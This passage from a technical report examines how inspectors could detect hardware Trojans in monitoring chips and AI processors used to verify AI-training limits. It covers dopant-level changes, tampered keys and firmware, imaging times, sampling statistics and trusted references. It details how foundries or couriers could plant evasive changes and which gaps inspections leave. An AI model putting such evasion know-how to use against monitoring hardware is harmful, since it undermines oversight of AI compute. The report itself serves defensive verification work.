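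Researchers applied this kind of change to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits. In the altered design, the attacker could choose a much smaller number, and the output still passed both the chip's self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from NIST. If a monitoring device used such a generator to make its secret keys, whoever planted the change could guess them.

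Becker and colleagues described the change as practically invisible to optical reverse engineering. They conceded that a dedicated setup might identify the type of dopant, but considered this impractical for a large design with millions of transistors.

### Making dopants visible

A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an ordinary SEM can distinguish the dopant types using passive voltage contrast, a technique engineers already used to locate faults in chips. It requires removing the chip's layers from the front down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the first wiring layer.

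The SEM's beam knocks electrons out of each contact. At suitable beam voltages, more electrons leave than arrive, so the contact becomes positively charged unless electrons flow in from the silicon below. A contact connected to a large conducting region receives enough electrons to keep its charge low, so it looks bright. If a boundary between n-type and p-type silicon blocks the flow, the charge builds up and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the contact looks dark.

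The test chip came from a 180 nm process and contained ten versions of a small circuit, with ten copies of each. All the versions had the same layout and differed only in their doping. Under an optical microscope, Sugawara and colleagues could hardly tell the doping types apart. At sufficient magnification, the SEM showed a different shade for each of the four possible combinations:

| Doping at the contact | Well | Role in a normal circuit | At 1,500× | At 6,000× and above |
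|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-type | n-type | End of a transistor | White | Dark grey |
| n-type | p-type | End of a transistor | Black | Black |
| n-type | n-type | Connection to the well | Black | Light grey |
| p-type | p-type | Connection to the well | Black | White |

The lower magnification is still useful for n-type wells, where a contact with the wrong doping appears black instead of white. The inverter that always outputs 1 includes this change. In p-type wells, contacts look black whether their doping is right or wrong, so detecting a change confined to those wells would require the higher magnification.

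### From a test chip to a whole die

Passive voltage contrast can reveal doping changes, contrary to the claim that they are invisible, but finding one on a large chip is still not easy. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says that electron imaging can detect the changes in theory, but that doing so is extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. The random number generator Trojan changes only 4 of the 32 transistors in each affected flip-flop, so an inspector can't rely on a coarse look at the whole die.

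A journal version of the Sugawara paper, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*, estimates how many images are needed. At 1,500×, one image covers about 63 µm by 84 µm, so an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 images, or roughly 5 per thousand gates. Telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification and therefore up to 16 times as many images, or about 83 per thousand gates. The 65 nm chip in the four-chip test, imaged from the back, needed about 7 images per thousand cells.

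Sugawara and colleagues expect their estimate to scale to newer processes because the magnification rises as the gates shrink. A chip with 100 million cells would then need around 8 million images, if each cell counts as one gate. Images with more pixels would reduce that number, but the pixels must still be small enough to show each contact.

Preparation may be as great an obstacle as the number of images, because the die has to stay flat while the inspector removes every wiring layer. The inspector also needs a separate chip for this, because back-side preparation removes or thins the silicon that supplies the replacement electrons. The shades depend on the beam voltage and scanning speed as well as on the doping. Comparing each contact with the same contact in other copies of the cell, as in template matching, should correct for some of this variation.

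No published experiment appears to have mapped the doping of a whole commercial die in this way. But nothing suggests the effect stops at 180 nm, and the journal version cites its use to locate a fault in a single memory cell of a 65 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging the dopants across a whole die to be costly and hard to do evenly, and recommend it only for selected areas. An inspector could start with the random number generator and the circuits that hold keys, but an attacker who knew this would put the change elsewhere.

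The published experiment also tested only the type of dopant. If a foundry weakens a transistor by doping part of its area, the contact may still sit in silicon of the right type and have its normal shade.

### X-rays and doping

Doping gives ptychography almost no signal, because it barely changes the electron density of silicon. According to Sugawara and colleagues, a doped region contains about one dopant atom for every 242 silicon atoms. If the dopant is boron, this lowers the electron density by about 0.3%. Copper has more than three times the electron density of silicon, so for the same thickness, the phase signal from doping is roughly 900 times weaker than that from copper. The number of photons needed grows as the square of this factor, so detecting the doping would take nearly a million times the exposure needed for copper, and no chip would keep its shape under such a dose.

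X-ray fluorescence is more promising. The beam knocks inner electrons out of atoms, and each element then emits X-rays at characteristic energies. The main limit is the smallest number of atoms the detector can distinguish from the background. Masteghin, Gervais and colleagues tested this limit at a US synchrotron, using a beam focused to about 15 nm, in *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy* (2023). They implanted patches of gallium in silicon and estimated that a one-second exposure could reveal about 3,000 gallium atoms at an unknown position. By adding up the signal from 16 pixels along each of a row of evenly spaced lines, they detected about 650 atoms.

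A doped region 50 nm deep would have roughly 1,800 dopant atoms within the area of that beam. This is too few to detect in one second but enough to detect with the longer measurement, so the sensitivity is nearly good enough. Masteghin and colleagues think planned synchrotron upgrades could make single atoms detectable.

The choice of element is a bigger problem. The researchers picked gallium partly because its signal is well separated from silicon's. Boron's X-rays are too weak to escape through the layers of a chip, and phosphorus's signal is close to silicon's. Arsenic would work much better, so an inspector might notice if it were missing from a transistor that should contain it. But the sample was plain silicon with only a few chromium markers for navigation, and the metals in a finished chip would add their own background signal.

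Fluorescence is too slow for a full scan, since one square millimetre would take about 140 years at one second per 15 nm pixel. It could be used to check a few suspicious transistors already located by another method, but not to find them.

In *Non-destructive 3D doping imaging of silicon sensors*, Xie, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026) mapped the doping of an X-ray detector's silicon in three dimensions, without damaging it, by taking electrical measurements with its own readout electronics. The map has a resolution of a few tens of micrometres, so a single point on it would cover hundreds of logic cells. The method also needs electronics connected to every part of the silicon, which a processor doesn't have.

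### The contents of memory and fuses

A chip with a perfect layout can still run the wrong program. Most monitoring devices would contain a processor, and what it does depends on what is in its memory. Many chips guard against unauthorised software with secure boot, which checks a digital signature on the chip's first program before running it. The key for that check, or a fingerprint of the key, is stored on the chip. If someone replaces the stored key or fingerprint with their own, the chip will accept their software and reject the agreed software, even though every transistor is in the right place. Baker and colleagues list thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware for secure boot among the things developers still have to build for AI verification.

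How much an image shows depends on the type of memory. The contents of read-only memory are part of the manufactured chip. If the designer sets each bit by the presence or absence of a via, an inspector can read the bits from the images and compare them with the layout file. But the designer can also set the bits by doping, as in the circuits on the test chip of Sugawara and colleagues. Each circuit had four bits of read-only memory that determined which logic function it performed, and only voltage contrast revealed their contents.

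Fuses are small elements that the manufacturer or owner sets once, after fabrication, often to store keys or switch off test functions. Some are thin metal links that a strong current breaks, and the damage may be visible under a microscope. In an antifuse, a high voltage instead breaks through a very thin insulator and creates a connection, which leaves a much smaller trace. Voltage contrast should in principle reveal this connection, because it changes how easily electrons reach the contact.

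Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge, which images of the chip's structure do not show. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so dismantling the chip does not reveal what that memory held.

Destroying a chip also reveals, at best, only that chip's contents. Each device has its own fuses and flash memory, and someone can rewrite the flash after the inspection. The parties therefore have to check the contents of every device they install, and check again later.

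An inspector can check the stored contents by reading them out electrically, but the readout passes through the chip's own circuits, and a Trojan there could report the expected contents while the processor uses others. The inspector can open and image a few sample chips to confirm that the readout circuits match the design. The parties could also inspect the devices while they are blank and then load the software and keys together. These checks would still miss a backdoor in the agreed software or chip design.

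Laser logic state imaging can read a chip's stored bits optically, without going through the readout circuits. An operator stops the clock, varies the supply voltage slightly and scans an infrared laser across the back of the silicon. The reflected light fluctuates where transistors are switched on, which shows the stored bits. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) applies the technique to dormant Trojans. The chip must be powered and its back exposed, and infrared light blurs neighbouring cells together on the newest processes. The technique also can't read a flash cell or a fuse directly, only the circuits that its value controls.

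The table matches each kind of change with the method most likely to show it.

| Change | Method that shows it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cell swapped for one with a different via pattern | SEM from the back, compared with the layout file | Dirt and noise still hide some changes and cause false alarms |
| Cell swapped for one with the same via pattern | SEM from the back, if the design bars both cells of each pair; otherwise perhaps images of the lowest metal layer | Existing chips that use these cells; custom cells drawn by a hostile foundry |
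| Wrong type of dopant | Passive voltage contrast at the contacts | Shown on a 180 nm test chip, but apparently not across a whole commercial die |
| Transistor weakened by partial doping | No demonstrated imaging method | Voltage contrast may show the normal shade |
| Altered read-only memory | Delayering if vias or wires set the bits; voltage contrast if doping does | Many more images for bits set by doping |
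| Wrong fuse settings | Electrical readout; microscopy for some metal fuses | Settings differ from chip to chip, and antifuses leave little trace |
| Wrong program or key in flash memory | Electrical readout of every device | Readout circuits could give false answers, and the contents can change after inspection |
| Wrong bits in working memory | Laser logic state imaging of the running chip | Needs a bare back, and is too coarse for single cells on the newest chips |

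## Inspection time and the number of chips that must be sampled

Most published images cover a small die or a tiny part of a larger one. Two states checking a shipment of monitoring devices would have thousands of chips and a deadline for installing the devices. What they can learn depends on how long it takes to inspect one chip and how many they examine.

### Time per chip

Inspection time grows in proportion to area, because the beam has to scan every part of the chip. It grows much faster with finer resolution. Halving the pixel size in an SEM gives the beam four times as many pixels to scan. For X-rays, the number of photons needed per unit area rises with the inverse fourth power of the smallest detail to be resolved, so resolving details half the size takes 16 times as long if the beam's brightness limits the speed.

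Levi and Aeppli report that the PSI team's laminography of a 16 nm chip took 30 hours for the 500 nm overview and 60 hours for the 19 nm scan of a disc 40 µm across. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 mm² of their 28 nm chip from the back with an SEM. The 4 nm image took 40 hours of data collection at 14,000 resolution elements per second, according to Physics Today. Each element is a cube 4 nm wide, so the 40 hours covered only about 130 cubic micrometres.

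The table scales these and two other scans to 1 cm², roughly the size of an Apple M1 processor. The last column is an unpublished extrapolation, assuming one instrument runs day and night and loses no time between patches.

| Method | Finest detail | Published area and time | Time for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptychographic laminography, overview | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 3.8 years |
| Ptychographic laminography, detail | 19 nm | 0.00126 mm² in 60 hours | 545 years |
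| Burst ptychography | 4 nm | 14,000 elements per second | 14,000 years |
| NIST laboratory tomography | 77 nm | 0.00036 mm² in 10 hours | 320 years |
| Laminography with an X-ray lens | About 50 nm | 0.0004 mm² in 1 minute | 174 days |
| SEM from the back, one layer | Vias inside standard cells | 0.962 mm² in 36 hours | 156 days |

For the two laminography scans and the SEM, the arithmetic is

100 / 0.09 × 30 h ≈ 33,300 h ≈ 3.8 years

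100 / 0.00126 × 60 h ≈ 4.8 million h ≈ 545 years

100 / 0.962 × 36 h ≈ 3,740 h ≈ 156 days

Treating the 40 µm disc as a square would reduce the second figure to about 430 years. For burst ptychography, a circuit 4 µm thick and 1 cm² in area contains about 6 × 10¹⁵ cubes of 4 nm. Imaging them at 14,000 per second would take 4.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 14,000 years. This estimate only indicates scale, because an inspector would also have to cut the whole die into pillars first.

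The 19 nm scan was only about 140 times slower per unit area than the overview, whereas the fourth-power rule predicts a factor of about 480,000. The overview was probably slow for reasons other than a shortage of photons, such as the time needed to move the sample and read out the detector.

*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes a scan at the Advanced Photon Source that supports this explanation. The scan covered 25 µm by 93 µm of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours, a rate at which 1 cm² would take 61 years. At each angle, the instrument recorded about 60,000 patterns with a detector that takes 500 per second. The detector therefore needed about 120 of the 129 seconds spent at each angle, so a brighter beam alone would hardly have shortened the scan.

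Faster detectors and smoother motion shorten scans. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) recorded up to 9,000 patterns per second without stopping the sample between exposures. Its top speed for a flat image, 273 µm² per second, would cover 1 cm² in just over four days. But a three-dimensional image needs many such views. Scanning a cube 20 µm wide took almost three hours, and at that rate imaging 1 cm² to the same depth would take about 85 years. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues, 2026) also kept the sample turning instead of stopping at each angle, and reduced the scanning overhead by a factor of 11. Its instrument was designed mainly for biological samples.

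The SEM figure compares well, but it covers only one layer and varies a lot between chips. Imaging took about 16 hours per square millimetre for the 90 nm chip, 12 for the 65 nm chip, 50 for the 40 nm chip and 37 for the 28 nm chip, so 1 cm² could take 52 to 210 days. The detection software needed only another two to five hours per chip. At the 28 nm rate, imaging one layer of a large AI processor such as Nvidia's H100, which has a die of 814 mm², would take about three and a half years.

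Laminography with an X-ray lens takes about as long as SEM imaging and records all the wiring layers at once. It may be the most promising way to image a whole die, but its 50 nm resolution is too coarse for the finest wiring on new chips, and the die has to be ground thin. Alignment also took longer than the scan itself, so an inspector would have to automate it to cover 250,000 patches.

### Forecasts and upgraded synchrotrons

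Levi and Aeppli expected the flux of coherent X-rays to rise by a factor of 10,000. A new ring design pioneered at the MAX IV synchrotron in Sweden would increase it by a factor of 100, and better X-ray optics by another factor of 10 to 100. They forecast that their system could then survey 1 cm² at 250 nm in under 30 hours.

The forecast is consistent with their earlier scan if time grows with the number of voxels. The area is 1,111 times larger, and resolving details half the size takes eight times as many voxels in the same volume, so the work increases by a factor of about 8,900. By the fourth-power rule, it would increase by a factor of about 17,800, and the survey would take 53 hours. Either time would be practical for a single chip. But 250 nm is much too coarse to check standard cells, and at 19 nm the same brighter source would need about 20 days per square centimetre.

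The Swiss upgrade was planned to deliver only part of the factor of 10,000. *SLS-2* predicted about 40 times more coherent hard X-rays, which matches the Physics Today forecast that the 40-hour scan could shrink to one hour. At 40 times the speed, the 19 nm scan of 1 cm² would take about 14 years.

Even that gain is still to come. Armborst, Aiba and colleagues report in *Initial User Operation of SLS 2.0* that the ring ran well in 2025. The beamline used for the chip scans was receiving X-rays by the end of the year, but was not among the five that ran experiments for outside users. The Paul Scherrer Institute still lists the beamline's coherent flux as "to be determined".

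The Advanced Photon Source is further along. HPCAT's *APS Upgrade Update* says that the upgrade received final approval in January 2026 and that the facility is fully operational. Rose, Deng and colleagues write in *The PtychoProbe Beamline* that one of its new instruments can make flat maps of areas up to 10 mm by 10 mm, or three-dimensional images of samples up to 3 mm in diameter. They expected to open it to users in mid-2026. A flat map of a whole die would be an advance, though an inspector would have to interpret ten or more overlapping layers. Neither upgrade appears to have produced a three-dimensional scan of a complete commercial die at circuit resolution so far.

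Researchers at the Advanced Photon Source warned in *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources* (2024) that brighter beams would speed up imaging as much as expected only if instruments and algorithms also improved. Computing is already a bottleneck. The *BeST* reconstruction of the 40 nm microcontroller covered about 42 µm by 42 µm and took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200, a processor built for AI. At that rate, 1 cm² would take about 2 million processor-hours, or 12 weeks on a thousand H200s. The uncompressed image would take up about 7 petabytes.

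Trained AI models can shorten this step. ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National Labs* describes a test at the Advanced Photon Source in which such a model processed 1.3 terabytes of ptychography data on one graphics processor as the data arrived. Conventional software would have needed about 2,500 processor-hours. However, a model trained on ordinary circuits might render an unusual feature as an ordinary one and so hide tampering. Inspectors could use the fast image to locate the important regions, then recompute those regions with the slower software.

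### Beam time and cost

A Verifier would also have to get time on a synchrotron. At the Swiss Light Source, a review committee ranks proposals from scientists in many fields. The facility scheduled 960 hours for users in 2025, fewer than usual because of the restart. In that time, one beamline running only 19 nm scans at the old speed would have finished 16, covering 0.02 mm² in total.

Chip makers have a similar problem. Fonseca and colleagues say that foundries need failure analysis results within about a day, which is too soon to wait for a synchrotron. The researchers' laboratory instrument now takes ten hours to scan a region that used to take 210 hours or more. A Verifier can wait longer than a foundry, but would probably need a dedicated beamline to inspect many chips.

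Few costs have been published, and nobody seems to have published a price per inspected chip. Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026) puts the upgrade at $815 million, but the facility serves many other users. Physics World's report on the 2017 scan called synchrotron imaging expensive but comparable in cost to alternatives such as transmission electron microscopy.

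### Delayering in parallel

Electron microscopes are much easier to multiply than synchrotrons. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up delayering by working in parallel:

- Take one copy of the chip for each layer, remove material down to a different layer in each copy, and photograph all the layers at the same time.
- Photograph several sampled chips at once.
- Divide each layer among several electron beams, or cut the die into pieces for separate microscopes.

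At 156 days per layer, one microscope would need 6.4 years to photograph a 1 cm² chip with 15 layers. Fifteen microscopes, each photographing a different layer on its own copy of the chip, would finish in 156 days. If the laboratory also cut every die into 100 pieces and had 1,500 microscopes, the photography would take about a day and a half. All three arrangements require 2,340 microscope-days per complete set of layers, and preparing the samples takes additional time.

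Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all this would be expensive. They cite machines that draw chip masks with 260,000 electron beams as a sign of what one instrument can do. But imaging is harder than drawing because the microscope must collect the returning electrons from each beam separately.

Spreading the layers over several chips also weakens the evidence, because the inspector sees every layer of the design but only one layer of each chip. This works for a change present in every copy. If someone altered one layer of a single chip, an inspector who happened to pick that chip would have only a 1 in 15 chance of looking at the altered layer.

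They also suggest scanning only certain components, such as the security module. If the module takes up 1 mm², scanning one layer takes about a day and a half instead of 156 days. This leaves the rest of the die unchecked, so it makes more sense for a known circuit on an AI processor than for a small device that the parties could inspect completely.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a shipment contains N chips, of which K are altered, and the inspector picks n at random. The inspector misses the tampering if all n come from the untouched chips. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is therefore

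P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table gives the number of samples needed from a shipment of 10,000, assuming for now that the inspector always recognises an altered chip.

| Altered chips | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 100 | 294 | 448 |
| 10 | 2,588 | 3,689 |
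| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

If the sample is a small part of the shipment, the number of chips needed for 95% confidence of including at least one altered chip is roughly 3 divided by the fraction that were altered. The size of the shipment hardly matters. If 1% of a million chips were altered, a sample of about 300 would be enough.

The required sample size depends on how few altered chips an attacker needs. A modest sample should catch an attempt to evade training limits, because that takes many compromised devices, but sampling is nearly useless against an attacker who smuggles a model through a single device.

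*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same kind of calculation for a proposed treaty on AI training. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen AI chips, read their serial numbers and activity logs, and look for signs of tampering. In Shavit's example, the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

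Imaging is far too slow for a programme of that kind. If every sampled chip spent 156 days under an electron microscope, the programme would need about 100,000 microscopes. Larger training runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations and a stock of 10 million H100s, Shavit calculates that 58 samples a year are needed. Twenty-five microscopes could image 1 cm² of each of those chips.

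Inspection is also much faster for a small monitoring chip. Ten microscopes would take about six weeks to image one layer, from the back, of 294 chips with 1 mm² of logic each. This is a strong argument for putting the monitoring functions on a small separate chip if the states can choose the design.

### When the inspector can miss a change

Real inspections miss some changes. If d is the probability that the inspector recognises an altered chip after picking it, the chance of success is approximately

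P ≈ 1 − (1 − d · n/N)^K

If inspection detects an altered chip only half the time (d = 0.5), the sample needed for 95% confidence roughly doubles, to about 590 chips when the shipment contains 100 altered chips and 5,200 when it contains ten. When it contains one, inspecting the whole shipment gives a 50% chance of finding it.

A d of one half is plausible for a Trojan that replaces one cell, since Puschner and colleagues found three of six replaced cells on their 28 nm chip. Most Trojans need several cells, which raises d. The formula also assumes that the inspector's chance of detecting the change is independent on each chip. That is reasonable if the inspector missed the change because of dust or noise, which differ from chip to chip. But if the attacker swapped two cells with identical via patterns, the inspector will miss the swap on every chip. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance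 of such a change can't get above 80% confidence, however many chips they sample.

Inspectors can measure d by testing themselves. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the research group Flashbots, suggests secretly mixing some deliberately altered chips into the sample. If the inspector finds all 20 planted chips, d is at least 86% with 95% confidence for changes of the kind planted. Making altered chips is expensive, and altering the layout file that the inspector compares them with, as the red team did, would be cheaper. Neither method measures how well the inspector detects kinds of changes that nobody thought to plant.

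### Changes to the masks and changes to single chips

An attacker who alters the masks alters every chip printed from them, so in principle inspecting one chip is enough to find the change. If dirt or noise gives an inspector a 50% chance of missing the change on any one chip, the inspector would need to examine five chips for a 97% chance of finding it.

A foundry can limit a mask change to some of the chips. One mask often carries several copies of a die, and an attacker might alter only one. With four copies, a quarter of the chips would be affected, and an inspector would need 11 samples to be 95% confident of including an altered chip. A foundry could also keep a second set of masks and use it for one wafer in twenty. This would affect 5% of the chips, and the inspector would need about 60 samples for the same confidence. The inspector should therefore choose chips from different wafers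 and wafer positions, which requires records from the foundry.

A packaging plant or a courier can alter a single chip. To find one altered chip in a lot of 10,000 with 95% confidence, an inspector would have to destroy 9,500 chips. Sampling does not work for this kind of attack, so the inspector has to check every chip by a method that leaves it usable.

Changes made to single chips late in the process tend to be larger, such as a swapped or added die, and X-rays or infrared can often reveal them. A fine change to a few chips is harder to find. Engineers already use focused ion beams to cut and reconnect individual wires on prototypes, and an attacker could do the same to a finished die. This is slow, skilled work, and the attacker would have to open the package or get hold of the die before packaging, but they might need to alter only one or two chips.

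### What sampling assumes

The formula requires a random choice that the Prover can't predict or influence. A Prover who knew which chips the inspector would take would tamper only with the others. The workshop notes in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* propose that the manufacturer register every chip in the batch before a public source of random numbers selects the chips for destruction. Two states could also generate the random number together. Each would choose a secret number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before either revealed its number, so that neither could change its choice after seeing the other's.

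The inspector must also confirm that each chip examined is the one selected in the draw. Shavit has the inspector check the serial number, which also shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip. But someone able to alter a chip may also be able to fake its serial number, so it would be safer if both sides sealed the batch before the draw and stayed with the selected chips afterwards. Any selected chip that the Prover fails to produce should count as a failed inspection. If the Prover could instead write off 1% of the shipment as lost or damaged, all 100 altered chips could be in that 1%.

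The workshop notes also propose distributing the surviving chips among the buyers at random, so that a manufacturer cannot direct an altered chip to a particular buyer. The participants did not complete a protocol. They did not resolve what to do when an inspector reports a Trojan in a chip that the inspection has destroyed, but they suggested carrying out the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

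Even a perfect sample describes the shipment only on the day it is drawn, so the Verifier has to sample again if the devices spend years in the Prover's building. If ten of 10,000 devices are altered and the Verifier checks 300 at random each month, the chance of picking at least one altered device is 26% in the first month and 95% after ten months. Destroying 300 a month would use up more than a third of the devices in a year, so most later checks would have to leave the device intact.

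### Destroying a few chips and scanning the rest

The obvious compromise is to destroy a random sample and scan all the other chips intact. The inspector can check whether the foundry made the agreed circuit by comparing the destroyed chips with the layout file, not just with each other. The destroyed chips also provide reference images for the scans, which show whether each remaining chip looks like the ones that passed.

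Suppose the parties need 9,700 monitoring devices with 1 mm² of logic each. They order 10,000, draw 300 at random and photograph those from the back with ten electron microscopes, which takes a little over six weeks. Meanwhile, technicians X-ray the remaining 9,700 and photograph them in infrared. If this takes ten minutes per device, one set of instruments running day and night would finish in about ten weeks. Replacing the 300 lost devices adds 3% to the order, which is inexpensive for a simple monitoring chip. Losing 300 AI processors would cost $9 million, at an assumed $30,000 each.

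The scheme covers the two easiest cases well. If a change affects at least 1% of the chips, the destroyed sample will almost certainly include an altered one, and a swapped die with a different layout should stand out in infrared if the back of the die is bare. The scheme is likely to miss fine changes to only a few chips. If ten of the 10,000 chips have a few altered cells each, the destroyed sample has a 26% chance of including one of the ten, and the scans of intact chips are too coarse to add much.

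Ptychography can't fill this gap at present, because it requires a thinned die and a high radiation dose. Even at the 30 hours per square centimetre that Levi and Aeppli forecast for a survey at 250 nm resolution, imaging 9,700 dies of 1 cm² would take 33 years of beam time. The same number of 1 mm² dies would take about four months, but a survey at 250 nm would still miss most changes to single cells.

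The inspector can do somewhat better by using scans of the intact devices to help choose which ones to destroy. After scanning all 10,000 devices, the inspector draws most of the 300 at random and picks the rest from those that look slightly unusual, with a rougher back, a shifted bond wire or a trace of rework on the package. An attacker who opened a package to alter the die may well have left such signs. The random part of the sample must be large enough to support the confidence figure by itself, since nobody can calculate how likely a careful attacker is to leave a mark.

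## What can serve as the trusted reference

The golden reference is the record against which an inspector judges whether a feature is altered. It has to specify what belongs at each position on the chip, what that should look like in an image, and how large a difference is acceptable. The inspector flags the feature at position p if

d(chip at p, reference at p) > m

where d is some measure of difference and m is the tolerance. A chip with no flags matches the reference to within m, and nothing more follows from the comparison. If the reference contains the tampering too, the chip passes.

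References differ most in how well they reveal a change made to every copy of a cell on every chip. Suppose a foundry redraws one type of flip-flop and uses its own version wherever the design calls for that type. The change is in the masks, so every chip has it. The new cell is as wide as the old one and stores a bit correctly, but a brief dip in the supply voltage resets it to 0, which an attacker could use to clear a security setting. One via has moved by 100 nm, enough to show in an SEM image. A cruder change, such as replacing every XOR gate with an XNOR gate, would make the chip fail its first test.

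### The layout file

A company that designs its own chip already has the layout file. Bao, Forte and Srivastava (2014), in *On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection*, use this file as their reference and assume the design is clean. They suggest ensuring this through trusted in-house design or formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification. This assumption is important. Behnam (2018), in *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, argues that attackers tend to prefer the design stage because it requires no access to a foundry.

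The inspector also needs the copy of the design file that stayed with the designer. If someone altered the file on its way to the foundry, the foundry's copy will match the altered chip and won't reveal the change.

Even an honest foundry doesn't print the file exactly as drawn. Light blurs very small shapes, so the foundry uses optical proximity correction, which distorts the shapes on the masks so that the printed result is close to the drawing. The inspector should therefore compare the chip with the designer's drawing, not with the mask data. Empty areas of each metal layer also receive small unconnected pieces of metal, which help keep the surface flat during polishing. If the foundry adds this fill, the designer's file won't include it. The inspector can ask the foundry for a file that does, but then has to check that each piece connects to nothing, since an extra wire would be easy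 to hide among them.

Manufacturing and delayering add random differences too. Bao and colleagues point out that a naive comparison would therefore always find a mismatch. Their solution is to draw two more outlines for every shape in the layout, one smaller than the original by a fixed margin and one larger. They then compute, among other measures,

f₁ = area(Y inside Z_in) / area(Z_in)

f₂ = 1 − area(Y outside Z_out) / area(Y)

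where Y is the shape in the image, Z_in the smaller outline and Z_out the larger one. Missing material lowers f₁, extra material lowers f₂, and both equal 1 if nothing has changed. Take a wire 100 nm wide with a margin of 10 nm on each side, so that the smaller outline is 80 nm wide. If an attacker thins the wire to 60 nm, f₁ falls to 0.75. If the attacker stops at 80 nm, f₁ stays at 1. The margin that prevents false alarms also hides any change smaller than itself.

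Software must then learn how far these values normally fall below 1. Bao and colleagues train it on one or more of the chips under inspection, so they don't need a chip known to be clean. In simulations with six circuits of 50 to more than 100,000 gates, the method detected added, deleted and thinned structures with very high accuracy. Training on suspect chips seems risky in the flip-flop example, though, because if thousands of cells depart from the layout in the same way, the software may learn to treat that departure as normal. A limit fixed in advance would avoid this.

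With such a limit, a complete layout file reveals the moved via. But some library owners give designers only each cell's outline and connection points, and insert the detailed drawing themselves just before mask-making. These designers know where every flip-flop belongs but not where its vias should be.

### A golden chip

With a trusted physical specimen, the inspector can prepare and photograph it the same way as the chip under test, so fill and rounded corners appear in both. A working specimen also allows electrical comparisons. According to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), most methods that look for Trojans in a chip's electromagnetic emissions still depend on golden data or labelled examples.

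It is hard to know that a reference chip is clean. Bao and colleagues call obtaining a golden model, or trusted reference, mostly an open problem. The usual advice is to delayer the chip and check it, but that destroys the chip and leaves only the images and any earlier measurements. An inspector who wants electrical data must collect it before delayering. These records apply to another chip only if it came from the same masks and nobody altered it individually, which is part of what the inspector is trying to establish.

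The inspector also has to check the specimen, normally against the layout file, so a confirmed golden chip is more convenient to compare against than the file but depends on it for trust. An unconfirmed golden chip made from the same masks also contains the altered flip-flop, so comparing against it would not reveal the change. A chip from a second foundry would help little, because that foundry would normally use its own cell library and the two chips would look different throughout.

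*Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging a Novel Golden Layout Model Towards Practical Applications* describes golden chips as extremely difficult to obtain and replaces them with a simulation. The simulation uses a golden layout to calculate how voltages should vary across the normal range of manufacturing conditions, and the result serves as the reference for electrical measurements. This method also depends on the layout being trusted.

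### Cells compared with cells, and chips with chips

An inspector can also use the chip as its own reference, as in both analyses of the four-chip images. Puschner and colleagues used a single cell of each type as the template, which works well if the attacker changed only a few copies of that cell. Dorschel and colleagues averaged their models from 50 examples, so the result depends on what share of the copies the attacker changed.

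If the foundry altered 30% of the flip-flops, the chance that altered cells form a majority of the 50 is about one in a thousand, so the model will almost certainly show the original cell and the software will flag the altered ones. If it altered 70%, the model will show the altered version and the software will flag the untouched 30%, but an analyst who looks at the flags will still see two different cells under one label. The method fails when the foundry replaces every copy, because all the copies then match.

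The replacement may still leave a clue if it is an ordinary library cell that the design also uses under its own label. The models for the two labels would then match, which is suspicious unless the library is known to contain lookalikes. A specially drawn cell like the flip-flop leaves no such clue.

Comparing several chips with one another can expose changes made to only some of them. The inspector photographs the same spot on each chip and looks for differences. This is useful against a courier who alters a few parts, or a foundry that uses a second set of masks for some of its wafers. It can't reveal a change in masks that printed all the chips. If only two chips are compared, a difference doesn't show which one was altered.

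### Known cells built into the design

Designers can put extra cells on a chip to serve as reference samples. *Golden Gates* (Shi, Vashistha and colleagues, 2019) proposed small circuits made of known cells, with a built-in test that checks their function exhaustively. The inspector thins the chip from the back, photographs it quickly and uses the known cells to classify all the others. The aim was to match the accuracy of full reverse engineering in a fraction of the time. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Using Combined Self-Testing and Imaging* (Vashistha, Lu and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a later version on a 90 nm chip and on a 28 nm FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. It reports that the method adds negligible power consumption, delay and silicon area.

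The samples can be trusted because of the self-test. A two-input NAND gate has only four possible input combinations, so a test can try them all, and a NOR gate would give the wrong output for two of them. If the foundry replaced every NAND gate with a NOR gate, including the samples, the test would fail. If it replaced every NAND gate except the samples, the replaced cells would no longer look like the samples.

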